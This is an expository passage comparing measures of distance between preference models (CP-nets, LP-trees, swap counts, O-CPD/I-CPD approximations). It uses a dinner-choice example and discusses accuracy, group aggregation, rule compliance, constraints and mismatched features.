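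A simpler measure considers only pairs of outcomes that differ in a single feature. Ali, Yang and Zilles (2024), in *Approximation Algorithms for Preference Aggregation Using CP-Nets*, call such a pair a "swap" and count the swaps that two people order differently. Every complete CP-net orders every swap, so the measure needs no penalty for uncompared pairs. Maya and Noah disagree about one of four swaps, a share of 0.25. Wicker and Doyle (2008), in *Comparing Preferences Expressed by CP-networks*, had already proposed a similar measure, which compares two people's tables row by row. For yes-or-no features with complete tables, it is proportional to the number of swaps they order differently. It predates the approximations of Loreggia and colleagues, who believed theirs were the first that a computer could calculate quickly.

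Two more friends show how the measures differ. Olga prefers fish to meat but shares Maya's wine preferences. Pia prefers meat, but wants white wine with it and red wine with fish.

| | Exact distance, p = 1/2 | O-CPD | I-CPD | Share of swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya and Noah | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Maya and Olga | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Maya and Pia | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
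| Two people who disagree about one of ten independent features | 0.25 | 0.001 to 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Olga and Pia each disagree with Maya about two of the four swaps. But Olga ranks four of the six pairs of meals in the opposite order from Maya, and Pia only two, because Maya ranks both meat meals above both fish meals. O-CPD and I-CPD reflect this difference, but the share of swaps does not.

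The approximations do less well in the last row. If no feature depends on another, the features can be put in any order, and O-CPD gives each feature twice the weight of the next. The result is therefore 0.50 if the disputed feature comes first and 0.001 if it comes last, although neither person's preferences have changed.

The exact distance may not be the best of these figures. With ten independent features, each person's statements order only 11% of all pairs of outcomes, because one outcome beats another only if it is at least as good on every feature. Penalties for pairs that only one person orders make up 97% of the exact distance. Someone who wants to know how much two people contradict each other may prefer the 0.10.

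### How accurate are the approximations?

Loreggia and colleagues tested O-CPD and I-CPD on random CP-nets, 1,000 for each number of features from two to nine. They took three nets at a time and asked which of two was closer to the third. O-CPD gave a different answer from the exact distance in about 9% of cases and I-CPD in about 13%. Both did better than two standard measures that treat a net as a plain list of table rows. With nine features, the approximations took 27 milliseconds.

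They also report that the average error is never more than 10%, but their formula lets overestimates cancel underestimates. The average also doesn't limit the error for any particular pair of people. For Maya and Noah, both approximations are a third too low.

Loreggia and colleagues lacked real data, so they tested their approximations on nets drawn uniformly from all possible ones. A feature that depends on one other has only two possible tables, whereas one that depends on five others has about four billion, so nearly all nets drawn this way have many dependencies. People's preferences about dinner or cars are probably simpler. Simpler nets leave more pairs uncompared, and the approximations go wrong on those pairs, so their errors on real preferences could be much larger, as in the example with ten independent features.

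In a follow-up paper, *CPMETRIC*, Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to estimate the exact distance between two nets from their diagrams and tables. They used nets with three to seven features. Where enough nets existed, they trained on 900 and tested on 100 others. With four or more features, the estimates were off by about 0.025 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error of I-CPD fell from 0.053 with four features to 0.037 with seven, so the network's advantage shrank as the nets grew. With seven features, the network took 0.14 milliseconds per comparison and I-CPD took 4.65.

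Training the network, however, requires exact distances for hundreds of thousands of pairs. Computing these takes exponential time, so training is least practical for large nets, where a shortcut would be most useful. The researchers hope to reuse what a network learns on small nets, but leave this for future work. Most random nets are also a middling distance apart, so the training data contained few examples of people who nearly agree. The network's design doesn't guarantee that the estimated distance from Maya to Noah equals the one from Noah to Maya, or that the estimates satisfy the triangle inequality.

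### When some features matter more than others

Suppose Noah adds that the main course matters more to him than the wine. He now prefers meat with white to fish with red, and his ranking is complete. A friend with the same tastes may care more about the wine and prefer fish with red. Their CP-nets are identical, but their rankings differ on one pair.

A *lexicographic preference tree*, or LP-tree, records this extra information. It lists features from most to least important, with the preferred value of each, and the order can vary between branches. One traveller in Li and Kazimipour's example cares most about flying at night. Stopovers matter more to this traveller than the departure date on a night flight, but less on a day flight.

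An LP-tree always ranks all outcomes, so two LP-trees can be compared using the ordinary Kendall distance. Li and Kazimipour's algorithm computes this distance exactly without listing the outcomes. Each tree orders any two outcomes at a single branching point, or *node*, where they first differ on a feature. For each node in one tree and each node in the other, the algorithm multiplies a few numbers to find how many pairs of outcomes the two nodes order in opposite ways. The distance is the sum of these counts.

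Their second traveller ranks departure date first, then time of day, then stopovers. Three yes-or-no features give 8 flights and 28 pairs of flights, and the two travellers disagree about 20 of those pairs. In 15 of these, the same feature decides both travellers' preferences, but they want opposite values of it. In the other 5, a different feature decides each traveller's preference.

The time to compare two trees grows at most with the product of their sizes. Comparing random trees with 20 features took about 15 seconds on average, while checking every pair was impractical with more than 11 features. When the number of nodes and dependencies was limited, comparing trees with 50 features took about 25 seconds. Without such limits, the trees can grow exponentially. Li and Kazimipour leave incomplete trees for later work.

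The exactness comes from the LP-tree's strong assumption that no improvement in less important features can make up for a loss in a more important one. A traveller who cares most about flying at night would take any night flight over any day flight, however many stopovers the night flight had. O-CPD makes the same assumption about everyone, and also requires that all features have the same order of importance for both people.

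### One CP-net for a group

Ali and colleagues look for the CP-net that disagrees with a group's members about the fewest swaps in total. This CP-net can be far larger than any member's. In their example, each member's preference about the last of n features depends on a different one of the other features. Each member's table for that feature has two rows, but the group's best table depends on all n − 1 other features and has 2ⁿ⁻¹ rows.

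One quick method is to pick the member whose own net has the smallest total disagreement, which is never more than twice the best possible total. Ali and colleagues improve on this by taking each member's list of relevant features in turn, working out the best table for it, and keeping the best result. This is never worse than picking a member's own table, but whether it always comes closer than a factor of two is an open question.

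### Distance from a rule

Loreggia and colleagues also want to compare a person's preferences with external priorities, such as ethical principles, feasibility constraints or business values. Their example is a hiring committee whose preferences over candidates should be checked against laws and guidelines on diversity. In *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*, the same four researchers express such priorities as a CP-net too, and use the distance between the two orders to measure how compatible the preferences are with the priorities.

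This works best when the priorities cover every feature. Suppose a guideline ranks fish above meat but doesn't cover wine. Olga follows it completely, but her distance from it is 0.33 at p = 1/2 because she orders four pairs that the guideline leaves open. Maya contradicts it, and her distance is 0.67. To check compliance, it makes more sense to count only contradictions, of which Olga has none and Maya has two.

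A serious breach can also produce only a small distance. Ten yes-or-no features give 5,120 swaps, and someone who breaks a safety rule in a single combination of circumstances may disagree with the rule on only one of those swaps. If the rule matters because of what happens in that one case, the distance is a poor test, and checking the case directly would be better.

Feasibility constraints raise a different problem because they remove outcomes. If the kitchen runs out of meat, Maya and Noah disagree about the only pair of meals left, but if it runs out of fish, they agree completely. *Constrained CP-nets Similarity*, by Alkhiri and Mouhoub, proposes a measure for CP-nets with constraints. It requires both people to have the same features, dependencies and constraints, and calculates the share of swaps on which they agree, including swaps between meals that the kitchen can't serve. Maya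 and Noah would therefore score 0.75 in both cases. The paper also suggests comparing only each person's best feasible outcomes, which takes the constraints into account, but finding those outcomes is NP-hard.

### Do both people see the same features?

Most of these methods assume that both people describe outcomes by the same features. Loreggia and colleagues leave CP-nets with different features for later work. Wicker and Doyle's measure can compare such nets by expanding both to a common set of features. If Maya prefers cake to fruit for dessert and Noah doesn't mention dessert, the measure treats him as having no preference about it and counts each comparison as half a disagreement. That may be wrong, as with films that someone leaves off a list, because Noah may have a firm preference that nobody asked about.

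Adding missing features isn't always enough, because people can divide the same outcomes into features in different ways. Maya might classify wine by whether it suits the food rather than by whether it is red or white. Her preferences then no longer depend on each other, because she prefers meat to fish, and wine that suits the food to wine that doesn't, all else equal.

This sounds like what she said before, but "all else equal" now means keeping the match the same, instead of the colour of the wine. When she compares meat with fish, she therefore compares meat and red with fish and white. Her statements still put meat with red first and fish with red last, but they don't settle the order of meat with white and fish with white. Noah does order that pair, so his distance from Maya rises from 0.25 to 0.33, although neither has changed their mind about any meal.
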